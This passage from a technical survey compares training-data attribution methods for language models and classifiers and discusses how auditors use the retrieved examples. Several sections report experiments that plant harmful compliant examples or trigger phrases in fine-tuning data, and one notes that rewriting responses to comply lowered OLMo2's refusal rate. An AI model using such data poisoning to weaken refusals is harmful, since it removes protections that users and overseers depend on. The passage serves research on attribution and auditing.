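| Relative influence | 7.1 | 53.7 | 6.8 | 34.7 |
| Gradient dot product | 5.8 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 44.6 |
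| Gradient cosine | 8.2 | 52.8 | 3.0 | 27.9 |

When 500 texts were removed, every method did far better than random choice. On reviews, a plain search among vectors did about as well as the gradient methods. On the inference task, the gradient dot product and the influence function did best. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the gradient methods, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed gradients only for the last layer. Using the top five layers took about five minutes per query, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for one layer.

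With 50 texts removed, the differences are small, and on inference three of the four gradient methods were within about two points of random choice. Random removals also varied by about two points, and removing 500 random texts changed the answer less than removing 50, which must be noise. The effect of removing a single text would normally be far too small to see. The large falls after removing 500 texts may have little to do with the particular query. Most of those texts probably carried the predicted label, so the model lost a good part of one class. Removing random texts with that label would show how much of the fall this accounts for.

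### Whether different methods agree

Pezeshkpour's group also compared the rankings, using 100 queries and 500 training texts. Adding the Hessian hardly changed the order that gradients alone produced. Rankings from vectors correlated only modestly with rankings from gradients. The two families of methods therefore gave different texts, yet removing the texts from either family lowered the model's confidence. Both results can hold because a classifier can learn the same thing from many different texts.

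Simple retrieval also exposed the shared-word cue well in 2021. For HANS queries that BERT wrongly classified as entailment, the average word overlap between the two sentences of the top training example was 0.56 for the nearest vectors, 0.55 for the gradient cosine and 0.43 for the influence function, compared with 0.40 for random examples.

Schoenegger and Roth compared methods on generative models, scoring 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset, and found considerably lower correlations. The correlation between gradients and embedding models was negligible. In their hand-checked maths examples, gradients shared at most two of the top five texts with each of the other three methods for any query.

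Their test on random pairs of documents, where methods from different families mostly stayed below 65 percent, needs some care. If two rankings put a share p of all pairs in the same order, their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is

τ = 2p − 1,

so 65 percent corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3 and 75 percent to 0.5. The test also fits a weight for each query, and this weight may be negative. Two methods that rank the documents in exactly opposite orders can therefore score 100 percent. This probably explains why the gradient dot product predicted the influence function's choices well although their average correlation was close to zero: the correlation may be positive for some queries and negative for others. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that low average correlation need not prevent one method from replacing another. That is only safe for someone who knows, for each query, which way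 round the substitute ranks the texts.

### Why influence estimates miss the result of retraining

Influence functions are meant to predict how removing training examples would change a model, so researchers have compared their predictions with the results of retraining without those examples. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that the estimates were fairly accurate for small image networks but often wrong for deep and wide networks. Accuracy also depended on the training settings and the choice of query.

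A tiny model shows one reason. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Text A has the features (1, 1) and text B has (1, 0), and the correct output for both is 2. Gradient descent on the two texts ends at the weights (2, 0), which fit both perfectly. For a query with B's features, the output is 2. If the developer removes B and continues training, the weights stay the same because the model already fits A. If the developer instead retrains from zero on A alone, the weights end at (1, 1), and the output for the query falls to 1.

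The influence function gives B an effect of zero because B's loss gradient is zero. This is correct if training continues from the current parameters, but wrong if the model is retrained from scratch. When a network has more parameters than training texts, many parameter settings fit the data equally well, and the starting point helps determine which one training reaches.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. The first is the starting point. The second is damping, a small term that researchers add to the Hessian so that they can invert it, which has the same effect as penalising the parameters for moving away from their current values. The third is early stopping. If training ended before it reached an optimum, much of the change after retraining may come from training for longer. These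 three sources accounted for most of the mismatch on every task in the paper. The other two are calculation errors, from treating a curved response as a straight line and from inverting the Hessian only approximately. For most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions are reasonably accurate answers to a different question. Let θ₀ be the trained parameters and D(θ) the average change in the model's predictions on the training texts. The influence function approximates the parameters θ that minimise

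D(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖² − ε ℓ(z, θ),

where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on training text z, λ is the damping and ε is 1/N for a single text. The last term pushes the model to fit z less well, while the other two hold its predictions and parameters near their original values. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it as the target for large models.

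Under this reply, the calculation is still valid but explains less. An auditor can learn how strongly the present model's answer depends on its fit to z, which is useful for finding mislabelled texts, but not what the model would have answered without z in its training data. Most readers would take "because of this training example" to mean the latter. For example, Text B scores zero even though it is identical to the query and made a large difference to the answer.

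Following the actual training run comes closer to answering the original question, but requires a record of that run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left one text out of one recorded update and repeated the rest of the run unchanged. They compared the true effects with two estimates, one that assumes plain gradient descent and one that follows AdamW, the optimiser they had used. For GPT-2, the rank correlation with the true effects was 0.37 to 0.48 for the gradient descent estimate and 0.73 to 0.84 for the AdamW estimate. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the corresponding ranges were 0.16 to 0.33 and 0.28 to 0.67.

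A twelvefold increase in the learning rate lowered the matching formula's correlation on Llama from 0.67 to 0.28, because the straight-line approximation is less accurate for larger steps. An auditor who has only the finished model can't tell how large the error is.

### Further training on the retrieved texts

A researcher can also train the finished model slightly more on the retrieved texts and see whether the query's answer becomes more probable. *LoRIF* used this check, as did Berdoz and colleagues, and it takes far less computation than repeating the original training. It shows whether the present answer responds to the texts, but not whether they originally shaped it, because a text the model had never seen could also pass. The check also favours gradient methods, whose scores estimate the effect of such extra training.

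### Planting texts with a known effect

The simplest planted check uses a training text as the query, so a method should return that same text. In the 2021 comparison, the cosine between vectors returned it every time, and the gradient cosine returned it for 96 percent of the review sentences and 93 percent of the inference examples. The ordinary influence function and the gradient dot product almost never returned it, again because of a few texts with very large gradients. Failing this check is a clear warning about a method, but passing is only weak evidence in its favor, because any program that compares strings would also pass.

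In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with different numbers of harmless instructions. Llama 2 initially complied with 0.24 percent of new harmful requests. This rose to 0.48 percent after fine-tuning on harmless texts only and to 90.48 percent after fine-tuning on a mixture. The harmful texts as a group therefore caused this increase, and a good method should find them when the query is a new harmful request.

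The mixture contained 230 harmless texts, so a random choice would pick a harmful one 8 percent of the time. For Llama 2, comparing last-layer vectors ranked a harmful text first for 97.7 percent of queries, while the gradient dot product did so for 0.1 percent. Two influence methods, LiSSA and DataInf, did so for 0.3 and 7.3 percent. For a query about insider trading, the vector comparison retrieved instructions for identity theft, while the other methods retrieved texts about recycling paper or linear regression.

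The vectors were less effective further down the list. The top 20 texts included 51 percent of all the harmful texts for Llama 2, but only 16 percent for Mistral. A reader who sees only the top example would have a useful starting point, but someone using the top 20 to clean the dataset would miss most of the harmful texts for Mistral.

Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions perform poorly on large language models in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not change behaviour. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because random noise can't explain a score of 0.1 percent where chance would give 8 percent. The method was probably returning the same few harmless texts repeatedly. The usual remedy is to divide by gradient length, which their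 formula doesn't do. In the toxic-chat test by Kachler and colleagues, gradient cosines did much better than the model's own vectors, although DataInf was again weak.

The planted texts also resemble the queries in subject, so a general embedding model with no access to Llama 2 might have found them too. Li and colleagues did not test this, since they compared only methods that use the examined model. In another test, they planted up to five trigger phrases and looked for training texts with the same trigger as the query. With five triggers, the vectors ranked such a text first for 100 percent of queries on Llama 2 and 96 percent on Mistral, compared with 16 to 43 percent for the other methods. Triggers are less tied to subject, but a search for shared words might still find the matching texts.

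### The property in question or a companion

Texts that share one property with a query usually share others. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these properties by controlling the training data. They chose a property, such as a type of sentence or a fact about two named things, and trained one model on a complete corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The sentences with the property evidently enabled the first model to answer these queries correctly, so an influence method should retrieve them.

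Each query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Subtracting a training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one cancels much of what the two have in common. The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers tested gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the gradients.

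For the largest training set, the share of the top ten sentences that had the property varied widely by property. The best influence method reached 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars", at most 51 percent for certain questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best figures were 35 percent on a general corpus and 26 percent on Wikipedia. A search by word overlap got 100 percent on reflexives, as expected, since the word itself identifies the construction. K-FAC did best on grammar, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall.

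Facts were also difficult to isolate. Removing the relevant sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, and there were only 261 facts that the complete model got right and the filtered one got wrong. Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for these facts, 66 percent mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 percent of the top ten, and most of them named one of the right things. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to normalisation by gradient length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text and so biases the results towards such texts.

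A sentence without the property can still be relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it links a boy with "his", which could help a model choose "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues judged most of the grammatical examples without the property to be relevant in this way. However, they didn't retrain the model without those sentences, so this part of their finding rests on how plausible the connections look.

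In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran that test. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences by relative influence and removed the top 60,000 that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then retrained from the same starting parameters with the same data order, which removes much of the noise that affects other removal tests. Altogether they trained 270 models with different groups of sentences missing.

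Removing the retrieved sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of matching length and word frequency, for every pattern and in all five models. The extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the retrieved sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by word overlap. Removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other patterns by only 0.3.

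One of the removed sentences says that several of ESPN's personalities "also portray themselves". It was among the most influential sentences for a pattern in which a reflexive pronoun must agree with a subject that includes a relative clause. The sentence has a reflexive pronoun and a subject but no relative clause, so it lacks the full pattern even though it belongs to a group that was shown to help the model learn that pattern.

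This is strong evidence that influence scores can find useful groups in small models, but it doesn't validate the top ten sentences, let alone a single one. The largest falls also tended to come from patterns that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the models started at 31 percent accuracy, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues suggest that such knowledge rests on relatively few sentences or on fragile surface regularities.

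### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

Removal gives much weaker results in fine-tuned models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of changing the same influential examples in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on one behaviour, declining to answer questions that nobody can answer reliably, and took 2.5 percent of the data from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced the responses but kept the instructions, then trained again from the same base model.

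Deleting or doubling the retrieved examples had small, unstable effects that often went against the prediction. Rewriting their responses worked much better. Models declined to answer more often when the responses were replaced with refusals, and less often when they were replaced with attempted answers. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

A smaller experiment tested how well OLMo2-7B refuses unsafe requests. The table shows its score on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher is better. The model scored 0.841 after ordinary training.

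| Change to the selected examples | Ranked most helpful to refusal | Ranked most harmful to refusal | Random examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the "helpful" examples lowered the score and doubling the "harmful" ones raised it, the reverse of what the influence estimates predict. Only rewriting the responses so that they complied had a large effect, and the effect was considerably larger for the examples ranked most helpful than for random ones. But much of the effect comes from the rewriting itself. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 with the most helpful examples and to 0.346 with random ones.

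Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find examples where changing the response has an unusually large effect on the model. This is useful to a developer who wants to alter a behaviour. The failed deletions matter more to an auditor who wants to explain a behaviour, because the original examples are the ones that could have caused it. A rewritten example is a different text with a different gradient, so a successful rewrite can't confirm the influence estimate for the original.

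Dai and colleagues removed a similar share of the data and found clear effects. Their models learned everything from that corpus, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps behaviour from earlier training and may refuse with or without the deleted examples. If so, a score computed over the fine-tuning data alone would miss much of what produced the behaviour. Repeating the experiment on a model whose complete training data is open could test this.

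### What a pair supports after each check

These checks matter when somebody claims that the retrieved text explains the model's answer, and how strong that claim can be depends on which check the method passed. Computing the vectors is enough to show that two texts have nearly the same one, so a method can fail every removal test and still correctly show which texts the model represents alike.

| Check | What a pair supports if the method passes | What remains if it fails |
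| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a group and retraining | The retrieved texts together contributed to such answers, and this text belongs to that group | No causal claim, though the text may have mattered if others taught the model the same thing |
| Further training | Training on this kind of text would move the present answer | The texts may still be alike for the model, but the pair gives no reason to expect that training on one would affect the other |
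| Planted data | The text is a good lead when the suspected cause resembles the planted one | Finding nothing suspicious does not clear the training data |
| Controlled removal of a property | The property the two texts share is a reasonable first explanation | The shared property may only accompany the one that matters |
| Agreement with another method | The match does not depend on one particular formula | The methods may be measuring different things, and the pair needs a label saying which method found it |

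Passing a test is evidence only about the method's average performance on the model and data in the experiment. To claim that one particular text caused one particular answer, a developer would have to retrain the model without that text, preferably several times from different random starting points, and check whether the answer changes more than it ordinarily does between runs. This is feasible for a classifier the size of BERT but not, in practice, for a large generative model. For large models, a retrieved training text can therefore at most be called a likely contributor.

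## Choosing the few examples an auditor reads

A similarity search may score tens of thousands of candidate texts, and a person will read perhaps five of them. The scoring methods rate each text separately, so five texts that all deserve a high score can still make a poor selection.

### What goes wrong with the top five

Near-duplicates have nearly the same vectors and gradients, so they appear together in the ranking. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text message that a classifier correctly flagged as spam. The four most influential training messages closely resemble one another, so a reader learns only that similar messages were labeled "spam". It would be enough to show one copy and report the number of copies, since a message that occurs forty times may matter more than one that occurs once.

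Some texts rank high whatever the query is, usually because their gradients are very large. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, looked up the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places, so each appeared about ten times on average. With relative influence, a normalised score, the number rose to 26,430. Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, cite a related criticism of representer points, that they explain the class more than the individual query. An auditor can check for texts that rank high regardless of the query by running a few dozen unrelated queries and noting which results recur. Normalising does not filter out near-duplicates, because two copies of a text also have the same relative influence.

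An auditor who reads only the highest-scoring texts also misses those that count against the prediction, such as text B, the benign comment in the toxicity example.

### Choosing two texts out of five

Suppose a classifier flags a comment that contains an insult and mentions a social group. This comment is the query. To keep the arithmetic short, each gradient has only two entries, and the query's gradient is (2, 2). There are five candidate examples, all labelled toxic, and the auditor can read only two.

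| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product with the query | Cosine with V | Cosine with W | Cosine with X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V, an insult | (5, 1) | 12 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| W, the same insult with one word changed | (5, 0) | 10 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |
| X, a complaint about a group | (0, 4) | 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Y, another complaint about a group | (1, 2) | 6 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Z, a third such complaint | (−1, 2) | 2 | −0.26 | −0.45 | 0.89 |

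Choosing by rank gives V and W, so the auditor reads the same insult twice and sees no sign that the mention of a group matters.

Choosing by coverage means looking for a selection that represents all the candidates. For each candidate i, one finds the selected text j that is most similar to it, and then adds up these similarities:

F(S) = sum over all candidates i of the largest sim(i, j) for j in S.

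This sum is called a facility location function because it can also help a company decide where to build a few warehouses so that every customer is close to one. For V and W, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.20 + 0.61 − 0.26, or about 2.5. For V and X, it is about 4.8, and no other pair has a higher sum. W and X tie with them, but V ranks higher than W, so the auditor now reads V and X, which are one insult and one complaint about a group. The auditor can also note that V represents two of the candidates and X represents three.

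Coverage takes no account of the query, so it only makes sense within a pool of texts that already rank high. Schoenegger and Roth, in their work on compact explanations, take the 100 highest-ranked texts and pick from them one at a time. Each time they choose the text with the largest value of

(Δ + 1)^λ / c^(1−λ),

where Δ is the amount the text would add to F, and c is a cost that runs from 1 for the most influential of the 100 texts to 100 for the least. With λ = 0 only the rank matters, and with λ = 1 only coverage does. Applied to the five candidates, with costs from 1 to 5 and λ = 0.5, the rule picks V and then X.

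Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, had earlier proposed choosing the m texts that maximise

I(S) + γ R(S),

where I(S) is the sum of their influence scores, R(S) measures how diverse they are, and γ sets the balance. They offer three versions of R. One is the facility location function. Another penalises similarity among the selected texts, and the third combines such a penalty with a reward for resembling the training data. They also pick one text at a time, which doesn't always find the best selection but, by a standard result, reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible value.

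Bhatt and colleagues' main experiments use the version that only penalises similarity, which differs from coverage. With a large enough γ, it would pick V and then Z, the candidate least like V, even though Z has the lowest score of the five and represents the others less well than X does. They accept such results and say their method would return a diverse set of outliers if the outliers were influential. They tested it on tables and images, not on text. For one misclassified clothing image, influence functions and relative influence both returned very similar images, while DIVINE's selection also included a coat.

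### Rebuilding the query's gradient

To compare such methods, Schoenegger and Roth needed a score for a whole selection. They measure how well the selected texts' gradients, g₁ to g_k, can be combined to reproduce the query's gradient g(q):

ξ = (average of ‖g(q)‖²) / (average of ‖g(q) − (t₁g₁ + … + t_k g_k)‖²).

The averages are over queries. The weights t₁ to t_k must be nonnegative and sum to 1. To find them, Schoenegger and Roth first compute the weights that minimize the error, ignoring both conditions, and then take the nearest weights that meet them.

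They report the score in decibels, as 10 log₁₀ ξ. At 0 decibels, the error is as large as the query's gradient, the same as if the guess were all zeros. The squared error is a tenth as large at 10 decibels and ten times as large at −10 decibels.

For V and X, the procedure gives weights of 0.5 each and a rebuilt gradient of (2.5, 2.5). The squared error is 0.5 and the query's squared length is 8, so ξ is 16, or 12 decibels. For V and W, the procedure puts all the weight on V. The squared error rises to 10 and ξ falls to −1 decibel, so by this measure the two insults are worse than using no examples.

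If negative weights were allowed, two copies of one insult would get a perfect score by offsetting each other, since 2 times V minus 1.6 times W equals exactly (2, 2). Making the weights sum to 1 lets a reader treat them as shares of importance, but it also means the weights can no longer shrink gradients that are too long. For example, V and X would reproduce the query exactly with weights of 0.4 each, but those weights sum to only 0.8.

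The effect can be much larger. If a text's gradient points in the same direction as the query's but is ten times as long, the text scores −19 decibels on its own. An unrelated text with a gradient a tenth as long as the query's scores −0.04 decibels. The score can therefore rank an irrelevant text far above a relevant one.

### How the usual selections scored

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small models on the full Tulu 3 instruction data: Olmo 2 (1 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion). They used LoRA adapters and computed gradients only for the adapter weights. They used a random tenth of the data, about 86,600 texts, as candidates and another 1,000 texts as queries.

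They ranked the candidates with the gradient methods DataInf and LESS and by word overlap, then selected 1, 5, 10 or 25 texts from each ranking. The table gives the scores in decibels for selections of ten. "Most influential" means the largest scores regardless of sign for the gradient methods, and the most overlap for word overlap.

| Selection of ten texts | DataInf | LESS | Word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
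| Most influential | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| Most helpful to the prediction | −21.52 | −21.81 | not applicable |
| Most harmful to the prediction | −22.50 | −21.79 | not applicable |
| Influence and coverage (λ = 0.5) | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
| Coverage only (λ = 1), within the top 100 | −19.54 | −19.28 | 15.50 |
| DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Least influential | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

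With either gradient method, the top ten texts did far worse than ten random ones. Coverage helped a little. With DataInf, it cut the squared error from about 194 times the query's squared gradient length to about 90 times, compared with 1.8 times for random texts. DIVINE did better than coverage with DataInf, but still far worse than random choice.

In one query that Schoenegger and Roth examined closely, the plain top five included several very similar prompts. Two of these remained at λ = 0.25, one at both 0.5 and 0.75, and none at 1. So the coverage method does remove repetition, however one interprets the scores.

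The low scores probably reflect the length of the gradients more than the content of the texts. A weighted average can't be longer than the longest gradient in it, so an error of this size is only possible if some of the selected gradients are more than ten times as long as the query's. These long gradients were selected even though Schoenegger and Roth had normalised the gradients before ranking the texts. The least influential texts scored best among the gradient-based selections, most likely because their gradients are so short that combining them is almost the same as guessing zero.

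Schoenegger and Roth defend that result by arguing that texts with little effect are the least likely to push the model away from its answer, and so suit explanations meant to support that answer. This is hard to accept as advice, because an auditor who followed it would print five texts with almost no bearing on the query.

In preliminary experiments, they also tried other conditions on the weights, including dropping the rule that the weights sum to 1, and the order of the methods did not change substantially. This suggests that length is not the whole explanation. But without that rule every weight could be zero, so no selection would score below 0 decibels with the best weights. The huge gap to random choice therefore depends on the rule.

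The word-overlap selections reproduced the queries' gradients with a squared error below 1 percent, or about 0.1 percent with coverage added. The queries came from the same dataset as the candidates, so near-copies of some queries may have helped. Schoenegger and Roth can't rule out that these texts had little or no influence during training.

### The check against further training

Schoenegger and Roth trained the model for one more step on the selected texts and measured how much this raised the probability of the original answer, relative to a step on the same number of random texts. They then compared this measurement with their score. The measurement itself worked, since in 98 percent of cases training on the query raised the query's probability more than training on a random text did.

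The correlation between the score and this effect was only 0.09 across all selections, but it was 0.58 among selections scoring above 0 decibels. The researchers conclude that a sufficiently high score predicts that training on the texts will support the answer.

The results are less favourable when each method is considered separately. Above 0 decibels, the correlation was 0.48 to 0.53 for texts chosen by word overlap, depending on the model. It was between −0.06 and −0.42 for DataInf and between −0.06 and −0.38 for LESS, so for these gradient methods a higher score went with slightly less support for the answer, if anything. The check supports using the score on texts chosen by word overlap, but not for choosing among the texts that DataInf or LESS ranked highest.

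They did not test whether any of these selections help a reader, which they say would require user studies. They also say that relevance, as they measure it, is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. For now, removing near-duplicates is sensible because it saves the reader's time, regardless of its effect on the reconstruction score.

### Supporting, opposing and contrasting texts

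AIDE, which Nematov and colleagues developed for classifiers, addresses the problem of one-sided lists. It sorts the training texts into four groups by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether their label matches it. It shows different groups depending on whether the user considers the prediction right, wrong or ambiguous. The three texts in the earlier toxicity example each belong to a different group.

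| Group | Effect on the prediction | Label | Toxicity example | Shown when the prediction is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support | for | same | A | right, wrong or ambiguous |
| Support by contrast | for | different | none | right or wrong |
| Oppose | against | different | B | wrong or ambiguous |
| Oppose by contrast | against | same | C | wrong |

For a correct prediction, the user sees texts similar to the query and texts from the other class that show where the boundary between the classes is. For an ambiguous prediction, supporting and opposing texts can show how annotators handled similar borderline cases. For a wrong prediction, the user sees all four groups and can look for mislabelled texts among the supporters.

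Nematov and colleagues also expect a spurious cue to appear in the supporting texts but not in those that support by contrast. Texts from the other class that contain the cue should be among the opposing texts. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that, with BERT, shared words marked both the strongest supporting texts and the strongest opposing ones.

Within each group, AIDE keeps only texts with unusually strong influence and then chooses the k texts that maximise

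sum over the selected texts of (0.2 × |influence| + 0.8 × proximity) + 0.5 × diversity.

AIDE measures proximity as the cosine between a text's representation and the query's, and diversity as 1 minus the average similarity among the selected texts. It counts proximity for every text but diversity only once for the whole list, so diversity has little weight in a list of five. That may be why AIDE chose the same texts as the plain top five for the query that Schoenegger and Roth examined closely. In their test, AIDE scored −20.70 decibels with DataInf, against −22.87 for the plain top ten. They had to leave out the parts of AIDE that use class labels, because their generative models don't have them.

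Nematov and colleagues tested AIDE on spam messages with planted labelling rules. One rule was that French messages are spam. They added 110 French messages to the training data and labelled 88 as spam and 22, which broke the rule, as harmless. A good explanation for a new French message should list French spam as support and harmless French messages as opposition. In AIDE's explanations, 99 percent of the supporting texts followed the rule and 90 percent of the opposing texts broke it. Ordinary influence functions did about as well, with 93 and 91 percent, but relative influence reached only 59 and 25 percent. The messages that broke the rule had a high loss, and relative influence ranks high-loss texts lower.

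For another rule, which labelled short messages with a question mark as spam, AIDE's figure for supporting texts was 88 percent, compared with 52 percent for influence functions. But the comparison did not include a plain nearest-neighbour search. French messages are easy to find among English ones by their representations alone, so AIDE may have succeeded largely because it weights proximity heavily.

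Nematov and colleagues designed AIDE to leave out opposing texts when a prediction is right, because the user already agrees with it. An auditor has more reason to ignore this rule than any other part of AIDE, because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. If the query in the toxicity example really were toxic, AIDE would show text A but not text B, which is the more informative of the two.

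## How auditors use the pairs and what access they need

A few retrieved examples can suggest a rule that a model may be following. To find out whether the model follows it, an auditor has to try new inputs. The auditor needs access to the model's internal vectors or gradients to find the texts it treats as alike, but can test a rule just by sending the model texts and reading its answers.

### From a complaint to a tested rule

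Suppose an online forum uses a toxicity classifier to hide comments, and an auditor wants to know what it gets wrong. The auditor first chooses which comments to use as queries. Some can come from errors on a labelled test set, and others from complaints by users whose comments the forum hid. The auditor should also include comments that mention groups at particular risk of unfair treatment, such as religious minorities, even if nobody has complained. Some queries should be chosen at random, including comments the classifier got right.

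For each query, the auditor records the prediction and retrieves perhaps five examples, using a similarity score that ignores labels and leaving out near-duplicates. The auditor should also record the classifier's prediction for each example and the exact version of the classifier, since retraining can change which examples are retrieved.

The auditor then sorts the pairs by whether the query's predicted label matches the example's label, and starts with very similar texts whose labels differ. For example, several hidden comments about mosque opening times and Ramadan recipes might retrieve examples that all mention Muslims, some abusive and labeled "toxic", others harmless and labeled "benign". Mentions of Muslims then occur under both labels, much as shared words did in the BERT study by Han and colleagues.

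Before any test, the auditor writes down the suspected rule specifically enough that a test could disprove it, such as "Replacing a neutral noun with 'Muslims' makes the classifier more likely to hide a harmless comment." "The classifier is biased" is too vague. It also helps to write down rival explanations, such as that the classifier reacts to words about prayer and fasting, whether or not the comment names a group.

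To test the rule, the auditor writes new comments in matched versions, such as "The Muslims on our street organised a clean-up" and the same sentence with "teachers". If the classifier hides 31 of 200 comments with "Muslims" and 4 of the same 200 with "teachers", the rule has passed a serious test. A version with "Lutherans" would show whether other religious groups have the same effect, and comments about fasting that name no group would test the rival explanation. If the classifier hides about as many comments in every version, the rule is wrong, even if it fitted the retrieved pairs well.

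The auditor needs new inputs to test the rule, because the rule was chosen to fit the retrieved pairs. Any five texts share many features, and a reader will usually find one that seems to explain the prediction. In the jumping man example, the auditor could separate colour from clothing by running the same sentence with the clothes but no colours, and then with colours but no clothes. Jiang and colleagues also wrote new prompts to find out when Tulu 3 produces "I hope it is correct".

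### How many tests an auditor needs

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives a mathematical account of audits that use explanations. The auditor sends an input, the developer returns the model's label and an explanation, and the auditor decides whether to continue. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that changing only that feature sometimes changes the prediction.

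The simplest method is to try matched inputs at random. If changing the feature alters the prediction for a share ε of them, the chance of missing this in n attempts is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

To have a 95 percent chance of catching an effect that occurs in 1 percent of cases, an auditor needs about 300 matched inputs, or 600 queries. An auditor who knows from retrieved examples where the effect is likely to occur needs far fewer, because the effect is more common among those inputs.

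Some explanations reduce the number of queries much further. A linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of w · x + b, where w holds the feature weights. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would receive the other label. The difference between the two inputs is always parallel to w, so one query shows which features have nonzero weight.

In the toxicity example with weights of 1 for insults and 2 for mentioning a group, the query had the features (0, 1). The closest point on the boundary between the labels is (−0.4, 0.2). The difference is (0.4, 0.8), which correctly shows that mentioning a group counts twice as much as an insult. But no real comment matches that point, because a comment can't contain a negative number of insults. A retrieved example is a real text, but it usually differs from the query in many features that don't matter to the classifier, so the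 result about a single query doesn't apply to it. Yadav and colleagues take counterfactuals from all possible inputs because the nearest training example may be too far from the query to be a good counterfactual.

Their definition of a testable property is useful beyond linear classifiers. A property is testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must either both have it or both lack it. Whether naming a group changes the prediction is testable in this sense. No number of queries can settle whether the model represents two texts alike, because two networks can produce identical outputs from different internal vectors. Queries also can't settle whether a training comment caused an error, since different training sets can lead to the same outputs.

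The theory also assumes that the developer is truthful. But a developer who supplies the data or the similarity scores can affect what the auditor sees, so the auditor should compute the scores independently wherever possible.

### Exemplar auditing on clinical notes

*Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification* (Schmaltz and Beam, 2020) describes a system that shows each prediction next to similar training examples and reports whether the classifier classified those examples correctly. The classifier assigned billing codes for diagnoses and procedures to discharge notes from a Boston-area hospital. In a version limited to the 50 most common codes, it learned from 8,066 notes, and test notes averaged about six codes each.

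The classifier was a convolutional network, an older design that looks for short patterns of words. Schmaltz and Beam split its score for each code into contributions from individual words. They then built a vector of 6,200 numbers for the word that contributed most, half of them describing the words around it and half the whole note. For every predicted code, the system searched the training notes for the nearest example of each of four kinds:

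- a true positive, where the classifier correctly predicted the code
- a false negative, where it missed the code
- a false positive, where it wrongly predicted the code
- a true negative, where it correctly left the code out.

The system turns the four distances d₁ to d₄ into shares that add up to 1:

shareᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + exp(−d₃) + exp(−d₄)).

If all four examples are equally far from the query, each gets a share of 0.25. A high share for the true positive means that the query resembles that correctly classified example more than the other three.

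One test note concerned a patient who had overdosed on a psychiatric drug, and the classifier correctly predicted the code for hemodialysis. The word it relied on was "hemodialysis", and these were the nearest examples:

| Training example | Matched word | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive | "cvvh", short for a continuous form of blood filtration | 0.263 |
| False negative | "cvvhd", a continuous form of dialysis | 0.150 |
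| False positive | "hemodialysis" | 0.206 |
| True negative | "ij", just before "cvvhd" | 0.381 |

The nearest example was a note without the code, although it listed continuous dialysis among the procedures. Schmaltz and Beam would send such a prediction to a person for review because the shares are spread out and the closest match is not a true positive. An auditor might also suspect that the hospital's coders treated continuous dialysis inconsistently and check more notes that mention it.

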